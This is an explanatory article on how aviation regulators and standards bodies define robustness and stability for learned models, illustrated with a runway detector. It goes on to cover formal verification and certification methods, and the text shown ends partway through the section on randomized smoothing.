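# Robustness and Stability of Learned Models in Safety Assurance

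## What can make a learned model change its answer?

A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers use "robustness" and "stability" to mean that the model keeps giving the same answers, or keeps performing equally well, after something changes. Manufacturers of aircraft, trains and cars need evidence of this before they can rely on such a model where lives are at stake. The change could be haze blurring a camera image, the manufacturer retraining the model, or an airport building a new runway, and evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

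Stability has other meanings in two neighbouring fields. In learning theory, algorithmic stability means that changing one training example changes the trained model's loss (a measure of its error) by at most a small, stated amount. In control engineering, closed-loop stability means that a system controlled by the model stays near its intended state or returns to it.

### The model and the procedure that makes it

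The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in a concept paper for manufacturers, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, defines a machine-learning model as a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs. In symbols, the output is

f(x; w)

where x is the input, for instance the pixel values of a photograph, f is the form of the calculation, and w is a long list of numbers, the parameters or weights. In a neural network the calculation runs through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple "activation function" to the next layer.

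Nobody sets w by hand. In supervised learning, the kind that aviation regulators have taken up first, developers collect a training set S of inputs with the correct output attached to each. A training algorithm A compares the model's outputs with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. So

w = A(S, r)

where r stands for the random seed and the settings of the run. The seed typically fixes the starting weights and the order in which the algorithm takes the examples. The settings, or hyperparameters, include the number of training rounds and the number of layers (a change in the layers alters f as well as w).

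*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, separates three sources of error. First, the chosen family of functions may not contain the true function. Second, the training set S is only a sample of the possible inputs, so the weights w that fit it best are not the best weights overall. Third, the search for those weights may stop at a local minimum, where every small step makes the fit worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. The second and third sources explain why w depends on S and the seed r. A different sample changes which weights fit best, and a different seed may lead the search to stop at different weights.

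### Three changes to a runway detector

A vision-based landing system, for example, computes an aircraft's position from the position of the runway in a camera image, using a learned model to draw a box around the runway. *LARD* (2023), which introduced a public dataset for this task, cites as motivation that if airliners one day fly with a single pilot, that pilot may not manage every task of the final approach alone. For the training set S, *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes images generated with Google Earth Studio and Microsoft Flight Simulator, alongside real landing footage from YouTube.

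**The input changes.** Haze settles on the lens, and the image x becomes x′. The weights w and the runway are unchanged, so the correct answer is too. Input robustness is how well a fixed model keeps its correct output or its performance under such a change, so it depends on how far f(x′; w) departs from f(x; w). Haze, sensor noise and low sun change the input by accident, but a person can also change it deliberately. EASA gives the example of someone projecting images onto a runway so that a landing aid warns the pilot of an object there.

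**The training changes.** The manufacturer adds a thousand images to S, or repeats the run with another seed, and gets new weights w′. The photograph x is unchanged, and the comparison is between f(x; w′) and f(x; w). Retraining stability is the extent to which two models from the same training process, run with different data, seeds or settings, give the same outputs on the same inputs. Two models with equal test scores can still give different outputs. Suppose each of two detectors misses the runway in 2 per cent of the test images. They may miss the same images, but if they miss entirely different ones, one detector finds the runway and the other does not in 4 per cent of the test images.

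**The surroundings change.** A model's answer can change when the model moves to different hardware, even if the input and weights stay the same. Developers train on powerful computers and then convert the result for the small processors used on aircraft. EASA calls the version that leaves training the trained model and the version adapted to the target hardware the inference model. (NASA's researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems*, instead call the finished model before conversion the inference model and the converted one the "executable inference model".) Conversion may include pruning, which removes nodes and weights that the developers judge unused. Even without pruning, the arithmetic can differ. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition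 can affect the result. In ordinary double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the machine adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it starts with the last two. A difference that small is usually harmless, but it can change a decision when two scores are almost equal.

The world outside the model can also change. If an airport opens a second runway parallel to the old one, a camera in the same position and the same weather now captures two candidate runways. If the airport instead turns the old runway into a taxiway, the picture looks almost the same from several kilometres away. The model then draws the same box as last year, but the box is now wrong because the right answer has changed. Both cases are called drift, which is a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and right answers. Stability in service is the extent to which a deployed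 model whose training is finished keeps its behaviour and performance over months or years.

Haze and a new runway are not sharply distinct, since both reach the model as altered pixels. In practice, engineers can add haze to stored images before the aircraft is approved, and they already know the correct box for each image, but they learn of most new airport layouts after approval.

### What certification asks for

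Certification practice differs between industries. In aviation, according to Delseny and colleagues, engineers first rate how severe the loss of each aircraft function would be, from no safety effect to catastrophic. This rating determines the function's development assurance level, from E for the least critical to A for the most, which sets how rigorous development must be. The engineers then break the requirements down until each piece of hardware or software has its own, and verify that the finished piece meets them. European railways add a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An independent assessor examines it. Car equipment has no such certificate, but new vehicle models must conform to national and international norms, and manufacturers adopt further standards voluntarily.

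Agogino and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence that a product can be relied upon. They use "evidence" to mean the documents and results that a development process produces, together with statements about them that someone else can verify.

Such evidence has to be about one identified product, so regulators want a fixed configuration. EASA's guidance covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones and will begin with learned systems. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA also expects developers to record how each model version was produced, from raw data to final training run, and to carry out an impact analysis if the hardware or software platform changes later. In the notation above,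 the approved object is a particular f and w on a particular machine, with S and r recorded.

The evidence also has to be about stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. EASA places it one level below the "operational domain" of the whole system and wants it to specify the ranges and distributions of the operating parameters, including where one parameter's permitted range depends on another's value. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example ODD for the runway detector. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible in the image, in clear daylight without fog or other adverse weather. The aircraft must be inside the approach cone of only one runway, and six parameters with defined ranges describe that cone.

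The list makes some of the changes above easy to classify. Fog takes the detector outside its ODD. The new parallel runway may do so too, if the two approach cones overlap, even though nothing on board has changed. Haze on the lens is harder to classify, because the list covers the weather and the runway but not the state of the camera. Writing a good ODD is evidently not trivial. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, criticizes EASA for making the concept central without telling developers how to define an ODD, and proposes a tabular language for doing so.

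### Why learned behaviour fits less easily

If a hand-written rule sounds a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, an assessor can trace each condition in the code to a sentence in the requirements, and a tester can check each branch. No comparable sentence describes what a runway looks like in pixels. The general requirement ("detect the runway") is written down, but Agogino and colleagues point out that the training data take the place of the detailed requirements, and that for perception tasks the data cannot be traced to the general requirement. They add that the usual scores, such as the share of misclassified images, are also hard to translate into safety objectives.

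Bezzecchi and colleagues, of Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, also describe a problem with measuring how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Testers of ordinary software measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised, and treat any part that no test has reached as a warning sign. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can yield 100 per cent coverage and the assessor learns nothing from the figure.

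Sources disagree about whether learned systems are unpredictable. On its page *WG 114*, the EUROCAE working group writing the joint aviation standard for machine learning attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Delseny and colleagues likewise call learning algorithms stochastic, in contrast to classical software. Bezzecchi and colleagues object that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Most of the conflict disappears when training is distinguished from the trained model. The seed and the sample introduce chance through the learning algorithm A, but only during training. Once frozen, a typical detector on fixed hardware with a fixed order of arithmetic returns the same box for the same image every time. However, nobody can tell from reading the weights w what the model will do with an untested image.

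Approval is still possible. Collins developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a more computationally demanding algorithm, and chose a function of low criticality (level D). It gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results against the requirements. These correspond closely to f, to S and r, and to the behaviour of f(x; w), and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance based on them. General rules are less advanced. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and a newer version of its concept paper the following June. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had yet to respond to comments on the proposals. The joint standard, ED-324, is still a draft and is due to be published on 31 December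 2026.

### A general scheme

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a definition wide enough for all of these cases. They observe that people speak of robustness as if it belonged to one thing, as when they call a coffee machine robust, whereas it is a relation with several places. There is a target T, the thing that should hold steady, and a modifier M, the thing that changes. There is a domain D, the set of changes under consideration, and a tolerance α, the amount by which the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if

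d(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α for every m in D

where d measures the distance between two states of the target. Nobody has to carry out all the changes; it is enough that the target *would* stay within the tolerance if somebody did.

Each change to the runway detector fits, with invented figures for the tolerances:

| What changes | Target held steady | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input x | The box around the runway | Haze up to a stated density | 10 pixels |
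| The training set S or the seed and settings r | The boxes on a fixed set of images | Any rerun with a new seed, or with up to 5% of S replaced | 10 pixels on each image |
| The hardware or arithmetic | The boxes on the same images | The flight processor in place of the training computer | 1 pixel |
| The world | The share of runways found | Airport changes over two years | A fall of 1 percentage point |

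Freiesleben and Grote describe the relation as causal, and they consider the objection that an input and an output may be linked only by a mathematical function. That fairly describes haze, and they concede that causal language is stronger than necessary in such cases. It is more useful for the last two rows of the table, where an engineer swaps a processor or an airport moves its runways, because those changes have physical effects.

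Whether a retrained network passes can depend on the choice of target. Freiesleben and Grote note that the parameter values of learned models are highly sensitive to how training is set up, and that many different values give similar performance, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Almost no retrained network passes if the target is w itself, but most may pass if it is the overall share of runways found. The individual boxes, which a pilot would act on, lie somewhere in between.

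The domain matters just as much, because the definition contains the words "for every". If the box jumps across the image at even one density of haze in the domain, the claim is false, however rarely that density occurs. An average over many hazy images is a different and weaker kind of evidence. A manufacturer also cannot claim robustness to everything, since every model performs worse under some conditions. The scheme measures change from a starting point but not the quality of that starting point, so a detector that draws the same box on every image would satisfy the first three rows perfectly. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance under the original conditions as a precondition.

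The scheme cannot supply the right domain or tolerance for a landing aircraft; those have to come from the ODD and the safety assessment. It does show what is missing when a detector is described only as "robust" or "stable". An assessor can test the claim that "the box moves by at most 10 pixels under haze up to this density", and that claim is clearly about changes to the input, not about retraining the model.

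## How do standards and regulators define the two words?

Suppose a supplier's test report on the runway detector contains the sentence "the model is stable". An engineer who works with international AI standards will probably take this to mean that the box stays in place when noise changes the image. An engineer who has been preparing training records for EASA may take it to mean that retraining on slightly different data would give much the same detector. Both readings have support in official definitions. Tests on altered images can support the claim about noise, but the claim about training needs several training runs, so a supplier that trained the detector only once has no evidence for it.

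### ISO/IEC: stability as a part of robustness

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, which deals with mathematical proof, defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change (ISO/IEC, 2023). The introduction gives the example of whether a network that labels a photograph "car" would still do so if someone altered one arbitrary pixel. For a given network and photograph, the answer is yes or no, and an engineer may be able to prove it.

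Besides stability, there are three other robustness properties. Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. Relevance is how much one input affects the output compared with all the others. Reachability is whether an AI agent acting in an environment can get into a certain set of states, for instance whether a drone that follows a network's advice can end up too close to another aircraft.

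ISO/IEC separates stability from sensitivity, which can look like its opposite, by the kind of input change. A stable network is unlikely to change its output when the change is noise, while a sensitive network is likely to change its output when the change is informative. In a runway detector, haze should leave the box around the runway where it is, but the box should move if the aircraft drifts left. Checking sensitivity therefore exposes a detector that draws the same box on every image. (The note on sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when the input changes are informative, but "more likely" would fit the definition directly above it.)

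A draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, dated 8 December 2025, redefines stability as the ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations of the input (ISO/IEC, 2025). "Invariant" is stricter than the earlier "extent", under which every network had some degree of stability. Because the perturbations must be "specified", the engineer has to list them. The definition of sensitivity now also includes the ability to keep outputs "within a certain neighborhood" when the inputs vary. If a box moves three pixels in haze, the system is therefore not stable in the draft's sense, although it may well pass a requirement on sensitivity.

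Robustness is a level above these properties. The ISO/IEC draft defines an AI system as robust if it performs as well as before "under any circumstances". No system could satisfy this definition if it were read literally, so the draft also requires the assessing organisation to define the intended domain of use and the conditions of interest. Robustness then has two parts. In-domain robustness covers special conditions inside the intended domain, including outliers and rare events. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness covers inputs or conditions that typically lie outside that domain.

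The draft's example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. A cheap microphone or an English loanword tests in-domain robustness, and an Austrian speaker tests OOD robustness. A change in proportions can also count as OOD. If the developers expected equal numbers of men and women but 80 per cent of the speakers are men, performance may fall even though each voice is of a familiar kind.

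The division depends on where the domain ends, which is often a matter of choice. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a way to compute the boundary of an ODD from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition i gets a function αᵢ(x) that equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined membership of a new condition x is

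α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

and x is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. The developers derive ζ from data they have held back and from a documented limit on how many valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. Suppose a certain sun angle has membership 0.5 from one recorded flight, 0.4 from another and practically none from the rest. Its combined membership is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, a test at this sun angle is about in-domain robustness. With a threshold of 0.8, the same test on the same images is about OOD robustness.

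### EASA: three definitions

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, has separate glossary entries for the stability of the model, the stability of the learning algorithm, and robustness.

**Stability of the model** means keeping the model's input-output relations under small perturbations:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

The double bars measure size. If the altered input x′ differs from x by less than δ, the output must differ by less than ε. For the runway detector, δ could be a limit on the change in pixel brightness and ε a 10-pixel shift in the box. This condition is close to the ISO/IEC draft's sensitivity because it allows small changes in the output. It is equivalent to the draft's stability only when ε is small enough to rule out any visible change, as with a classifier whose label either changes or does not.

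The formula leaves several decisions to the applicant. The glossary requires δ and ε to be positive but does not specify which to choose first. If the applicant may fix ε and then look for any δ that works, practically every neural network passes, because the usual networks compute continuous functions. For a continuous function on a bounded set of images, such a δ always exists, though it may be only a thousandth of one brightness level. The requirement constrains the network only when δ comes from the camera's real noise and ε from the safety assessment.

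Whether an input falls within a tolerance also depends on how change is measured. If one pixel in a million-pixel image fails and its brightness jumps by 200 levels, the largest change is 200 levels but the average change is 0.0002. A tolerance of 5 levels would exclude this image if it applied to the largest change, but include it if it applied to the average.

For a classifier, the formula cannot usefully hold for every possible pair of images. A series of changes, each smaller than δ, can turn a picture of a runway into a picture of a field. If none of these changes may alter the label, the runway and the field must have the same label, and so must every other image. The runway box avoids this problem because many small shifts can add up to a large one. A classifier can satisfy the formula only around selected images that are far enough from the point where the correct label changes. Proofs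 face a similar restriction in practice. The *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project for EASA by the MLEAP Consortium (Airbus Protect, the French test laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis), states that engineers can currently verify most robustness and stability properties only locally, except for some models with few inputs.

**Stability of the learning algorithm** means that the model it produces "does not change a lot" when the training data set changes. The entry gives no formula and does not define a change in the model. Few neural networks would pass if it meant a change in the weights. If it means a change in the outputs, the entry describes retraining stability. EASA's notes on how to comply cover replaced data points, noise and labelling errors in the training data, and also random initialisation, the optimisation method and hyperparameter tuning. This makes the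 entry much broader than algorithmic stability, which concerns a change to a single training example.

EASA defines **robustness** as a system's ability to keep performing equally well "under all foreseeable conditions", which is narrower than ISO/IEC's "any circumstances". EASA takes "foreseeable" from existing guidance for large aircraft, where it covers the full environment in which engineers assume the system will operate, including normal, non-normal and emergency conditions.

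For the learned component, EASA splits robustness into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions. Generalisation is about how well the model does on new data. Its usual measure is the gap

G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the model's error on the data used in development and E_out is its expected error in operation. Nobody has to disturb an image for this gap to appear, because a perfectly clear photograph of an unfamiliar runway may be enough. Adverse conditions include edge cases, which are rare in one operating parameter, and corner cases, which are rare in several at once. They also include data from outside the training distribution, hostile inputs, and singular points, where a mathematical function is undefined or stops being well behaved.

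### The definitions side by side

The table also includes the EU AI Act's provision on robustness, Article 15. The last column gives the closest term from those used for the runway detector.

| Definition | What changes | What must stay the same | Under which conditions | Closest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | The input | The network's output | None stated, though a note mentions noise | Input robustness |
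| Stability, ISO/IEC draft 24029-3 (2025) | The input | The system's output, exactly | Specified perturbations | Input robustness |
| Robustness, ISO/IEC draft 24029-3 (2025) | The circumstances | The level of performance | Any, inside or outside the domain | Input robustness, and stability in service if conditions shift over time |
| Stability of the model, EASA | The input, by less than δ | The output, to within ε | Small perturbations | Input robustness |
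| Stability of the learning algorithm, EASA | The training data | The model produced | Perturbations of the training set | Retraining stability |
| Robustness, EASA | The operating conditions | The level of performance | All foreseeable conditions | Input robustness, plus generalisation |
| Article 15, EU AI Act | Errors and faults in the system or its environment, and time | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The whole life of the system | Input robustness and stability in service |

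In the column on what must stay the same, the stability entries for inputs compare an output with an earlier output, while the robustness entries compare performance with earlier performance. A detector can perform as well in haze as in clear air even if many of its individual outputs change, just as two detectors can be equally accurate but miss different images.

Only EASA has an entry for retraining. For networks that keep learning in service, the ISO/IEC draft does require the operator to assess the updated network on both the old and the new data distributions. This would show whether each version is robust, but not how often the two versions disagree. None of these texts has a separate entry for closed-loop stability. The closest is reachability, which the ISO/IEC draft describes as a variation of stability or sensitivity with the AI agent in a loop, so that the test inputs form a sequence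 of the agent's own actions over time.

EASA and ISO/IEC also use some of the same terms differently. EASA considers data out of distribution when they come from a different distribution than the training set. The ISO/IEC draft compares them mainly with the intended domain of use. If the ODD allows a low winter sun and all the training images are from summer, a winter image is out of distribution for EASA but in-domain for ISO/IEC. The two also differ on reliability. ISO/IEC treats robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability, following its general quality model for AI systems. EASA's glossary defines reliability as the probability that an item will perform its function without failure for a specified period, and robustness is not obviously a component of that probability.

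According to the MLEAP Consortium, EASA connects robustness with adverse inputs and stability with regular ones, whereas ISO/IEC brings both under robustness because robustness has to hold in "any" condition. This is a useful first approximation, but it fits EASA's text only partly. It cannot explain the stability of the learning algorithm, which concerns changes to the training data. EASA's robustness also includes generalisation, which concerns ordinary inputs. And although the glossary classes edge cases, corner cases and singular points as adverse, EASA asks applicants to include all of them when they verify the stability of the trained model. An image of the runway in rare but permitted light therefore belongs in both the robustness and the stability tests.

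The MLEAP Consortium's description of ISO/IEC is also out of date in one respect. ISO/IEC published its definition of stability for neural networks nine months before the consortium wrote, in May 2024, that the term is largely absent from ISO/IEC's technical literature on information technology and usually refers to a material or a mechanical device.

### Robustness in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has legal force, unlike the standards and the concept paper, but its wording is much less exact. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The Act does not define robustness, and Article 15 does not use the word "stability". The requirement to perform consistently is closest to stability in service, since it covers the system's whole life and concerns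 performance rather than individual outputs.

The Article then requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The nearest term in EASA's glossary is "resilience", the ability of a system to continue to operate while an error or fault has occurred. A landing system might meet the Article even if its runway detector fails in haze, provided a reliable monitor detects the failure and another instrument takes over. The detector itself would still lack input robustness. The ISO/IEC draft likewise allows for robustness through organisational measures, such as handing control to an operator, and adds that an assessor may then have to test how well the system detects when a handover is needed.

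The texts classify adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, in different ways. Article 15 mentions them under cybersecurity, the ISO/IEC draft counts resistance to them as part of in-domain robustness, and EASA lists them among the adverse conditions. If a manufacturer reports its adversarial tests only in the security file, an assessor who looks in the robustness file may not find them.

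Aircraft makers will meet these requirements mainly through aviation rules. EASA wrote its first regulatory proposal on AI in response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15. It says it wants to support AI first in the aviation domains the Act identifies.

Harmonised technical standards could make the Article more precise, but few exist. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by then was part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which is highly generic and gives only an overview of assessment methods for neural networks.

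### One broad term or several?

The argument for a single broad term is that conditions vary continuously. Light haze is ordinary and dense haze is adverse, but nobody can say exactly where one becomes the other. If one team tests "stability" in ordinary haze and another tests "robustness" in dense haze, moderate haze may go untested. A single property that has to hold across the domain leaves no such gap. Stability and robustness also share some methods. The MLEAP Consortium rates statistical testing as suitable for both the stability of a trained model and its robustness in corner cases.

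A broad definition can also be adapted to different uses. *Lost in Vagueness* describes robustness as context-sensitive, because a system's purpose, design and surroundings determine which disturbances are likely to make it fail. A definition for every industry therefore cannot specify the tests in advance. But the paper also criticises existing definitions for being either narrowly technical or too abstract. An abstract definition leaves each assessor to choose the tests, metrics and thresholds, so two assessors could call the same detector robust based on quite different evidence.

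One argument for separate terms is that the two claims need different evidence. A manufacturer can show input robustness by studying one fixed model, but must study the training process to show retraining stability. The MLEAP Consortium considers mathematical proof suitable for showing that a trained model is stable, but not for showing that a training algorithm is, because the algorithm is probably too large to analyse this way. A proof about the finished detector is therefore not evidence about the next one trained, even if the report's title uses a word that covers both properties.

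The two words can also be confused. The MLEAP Consortium writes of the "robustness" of the training algorithm, the trained model and the inference model, and a few pages later a table lists the "stability" of the same three things. If specialists in the subject can interchange the words like this, a supplier and an assessor easily could. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a study of what aviation certification can teach the governance of AI, cites an aerospace paper's argument that AI requirements must be "clear, concise, and unambiguous", whereas the supplier's sentence about the stable model is concise but ambiguous.

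These arguments partly concern different distinctions. The best reasons for a broad term apply to ordinary and adverse inputs, which have no sharp boundary between them and which EASA does not separate. Separate terms are best justified for distinguishing changes to the input from changes to the training, because the object under test differs. It therefore seems sensible to give input robustness and retraining stability different names, and to describe the severity of the conditions with stated ranges, such as a range of haze density, rather than with another word.

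### Texts still under revision

Several of these definitions may not be final. The ISO/IEC text of December 2025 is a draft for review and comment. It may change without notice and, according to its cover page, may not be referred to as an International Standard. Contract drafters who need a published ISO/IEC definition of stability can use the one from 2023.

EASA is developing its rules on two tracks. Its November 2025 regulatory proposal, listed as NPA 2025-07 in the agency's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. At the end of May 2026, the agency's list still had no second AI proposal. In September,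 Ryan said the agency was working to apply the framework to individual aviation domains.

The other track is the concept paper. EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed third issue until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The requirement to analyse the stability of learning algorithms appears to remain, since Christensen and colleagues match it with a renumbered objective in the new issue. The glossary may still have changed, so an applicant who relies on one of EASA's definitions should cite the issue number.

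For an aviation conference in September 2026, EASA described AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The agency lists robustness testing and performance monitoring as separate parts of that evidence. The separation is useful because a test before approval cannot show how the model will perform after several years of service.

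The joint aviation standard is numbered ED-324 by its European publisher, EUROCAE, and ARP6983 by its American one, SAE International. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites it as a text in open consultation in 2025. Slides from SAE International (2025) show that the draft applies assurance to a "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, in hardware or software. Engineers treat this set as a single entity.

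That choice affects what a claim of stability covers. If a filter removes sensor noise before the image reaches the runway detector, the constituent's output may stay the same under noise that would change the output of the detector alone. A supplier who writes that "the model is stable" might have tested either the whole constituent or just the detector.

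## How is robustness to changed inputs proved or measured?

To show that a fixed model resists changes to its input, engineers can either prove that no input in a stated region changes the output, which yields a robustness certificate, or test a sample of changed inputs and count the failures. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, but these nearly always lie close to one chosen example, and the computation can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Sampling works on a network of any size and on changes that nobody can write as a formula, but an untested input may still cause a failure.

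### Local robustness, global robustness and the largest safe radius

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define a classifier as δ-locally-robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ with

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

The ∞ means that only the largest change to any component counts. If δ is 2 brightness levels, every pixel of an image may change by up to 2 levels at once. A wrong label that never changes also satisfies the definition, so researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's label is both correct and proved robust.

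The largest safe radius at x is the largest δ for which every x′ within δ of x keeps the same label. Engineers can narrow the range that contains it by repeated halving. At one test point of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Katz and colleagues proved robustness for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05, so the largest safe radius lies between the two. A further check at 0.0375 would halve the gap. The radius differs from point to point and is small wherever x is close to an input at which the model's decision changes.

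Global robustness requires that any two inputs within δ of each other, anywhere in the input space, get scores that differ by at most ε. The condition applies to scores because inputs on either side of a decision boundary get different labels, however close they are. To check it, Katz and colleagues join two copies of the network, feed x to one and x′ to the other, and search for a pair that breaks the condition. This doubles the number of neurons and extends the search from a small box to the whole input space, and they completed the check only for small networks.

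### The margin bound

A decision's margin gives a quick lower limit on its safe radius. Assume that every class score is L-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of size r in the input changes the score by at most L × r. At x, class a has the highest score, s, and the runner-up has s − m, where m is the margin. After a change of size r, the score of a is still at least s − Lr, and no other score is above s − m + Lr. Class a therefore keeps its lead if

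s − Lr > s − m + Lr

which rearranges to r < m/(2L).

With m = 0.6 and L = 2, the decision cannot change within a radius of 0.6/4 = 0.15. For example, a change of size 0.1 can lower the top score by at most 0.2 and raise the runner-up's score by at most 0.2, which leaves a lead of at least 0.2. At exactly 0.15, the two scores could tie.

A good value for L is hard to find. Take a network with one input x and two neurons. Neuron 1 computes max(0, x), neuron 2 computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The true value of L is 1, because only one neuron is active at a time. Working layer by layer gives L = 2, because each neuron changes at most as fast as x and the output adds two of them. Doubling L halves the radius that the bound can certify, and in a deep network such overestimates can multiply from layer to layer.

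Estimating L from sampled inputs gives a smaller number, but the sample may miss the place where the score changes fastest. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods describes such an estimate and advises using it only to compare models, not as an absolute measure of robustness.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver searches for a counterexample to a property and proves the property by showing that none exists. Most solvers are built for networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For any fixed choice of which neurons are positive, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve efficiently. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ such choices, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

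Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of these combinations by letting its equations be temporarily wrong. It gives every neuron two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after. In the two-neuron network above, it might have to find out whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1:

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
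2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons, so the solver sets the "after" value of neuron 1 to 0.5.
3. Its "before" value is still 0, which contradicts the ReLU. The solver raises that to 0.5 as well.
4. The "before" value of neuron 1 equals x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The "before" value of neuron 2 equals −x and becomes −0.5. Its "after" value of 0 is already correct, and the search ends with the answer x = 0.5.

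The solver never had to split the search into separate cases for a neuron being active or inactive. In larger problems, it does so only after repairing the same neuron five times. It also tightens the upper and lower limits on each variable as it goes. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10 per cent of the neurons, these limits determined whether each remaining neuron was active or inactive.

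An exact solver needs a formula for the property and an activation function it can handle. Given enough time, it always reaches an answer, but that answer is about ideal arithmetic. Reluplex itself calculates in floating point for speed and checks the accumulated rounding error, but its developers acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation replaces the search with a single pass through the network. The engineer starts with a range for each input and works out, layer by layer, a range for each neuron that is certain to contain every value that neuron can take.

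Suppose the input x of the two-neuron network lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Neuron 1 computes max(0, x), so its range is 0 to 0.3. Neuron 2 computes max(0, −x), so its range is 0 to 0.1. The output is the sum of the two, so its calculated range is 0 to 0.4. This calculation cannot confirm a requirement that the output stay below 0.35, even though the requirement is met, since the output never exceeds 0.3. The calculated range is too wide because it adds the highest value of neuron 1, which occurs at x = 0.3, to the highest value of neuron 2, which occurs at x = −0.1, and x cannot have both values at once.

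One way to repair this is to split the input range at 0. Between −0.1 and 0, only neuron 2 is active and the output is at most 0.1. Between 0 and 0.3, only neuron 1 is active and the output is at most 0.3. The other way is to bound each neuron with a straight line in x instead of a fixed number. On this range, neuron 1 is at most 0.75x + 0.075 and neuron 2 is at most 0.075 − 0.25x, so their sum is at most 0.5x + 0.15, which is at most 0.3 when x is at most 0.3. Because both lines are written in terms of x, the combined bound accounts for the two neurons depending on the same input.

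For a classifier, the engineer computes a lower bound on the difference between the top score and each of the others. If every bound is above zero, this proves that the label cannot change, subject to the same caveat about rounding. A negative result shows only that the bounds were too loose to prove this. The leading tools therefore combine line bounds with repeated splitting, which, given enough time, can settle cases that a single pass cannot.

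### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes the model to make it easier to certify. The engineer makes many copies of the input and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every component of each copy. The original classifier then labels each noisy copy, and the most frequent label is the answer.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If somebody now moves the input by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case the boundary between the labels is a flat surface at right angles to the movement, and p falls to

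Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The label keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which means that

r < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

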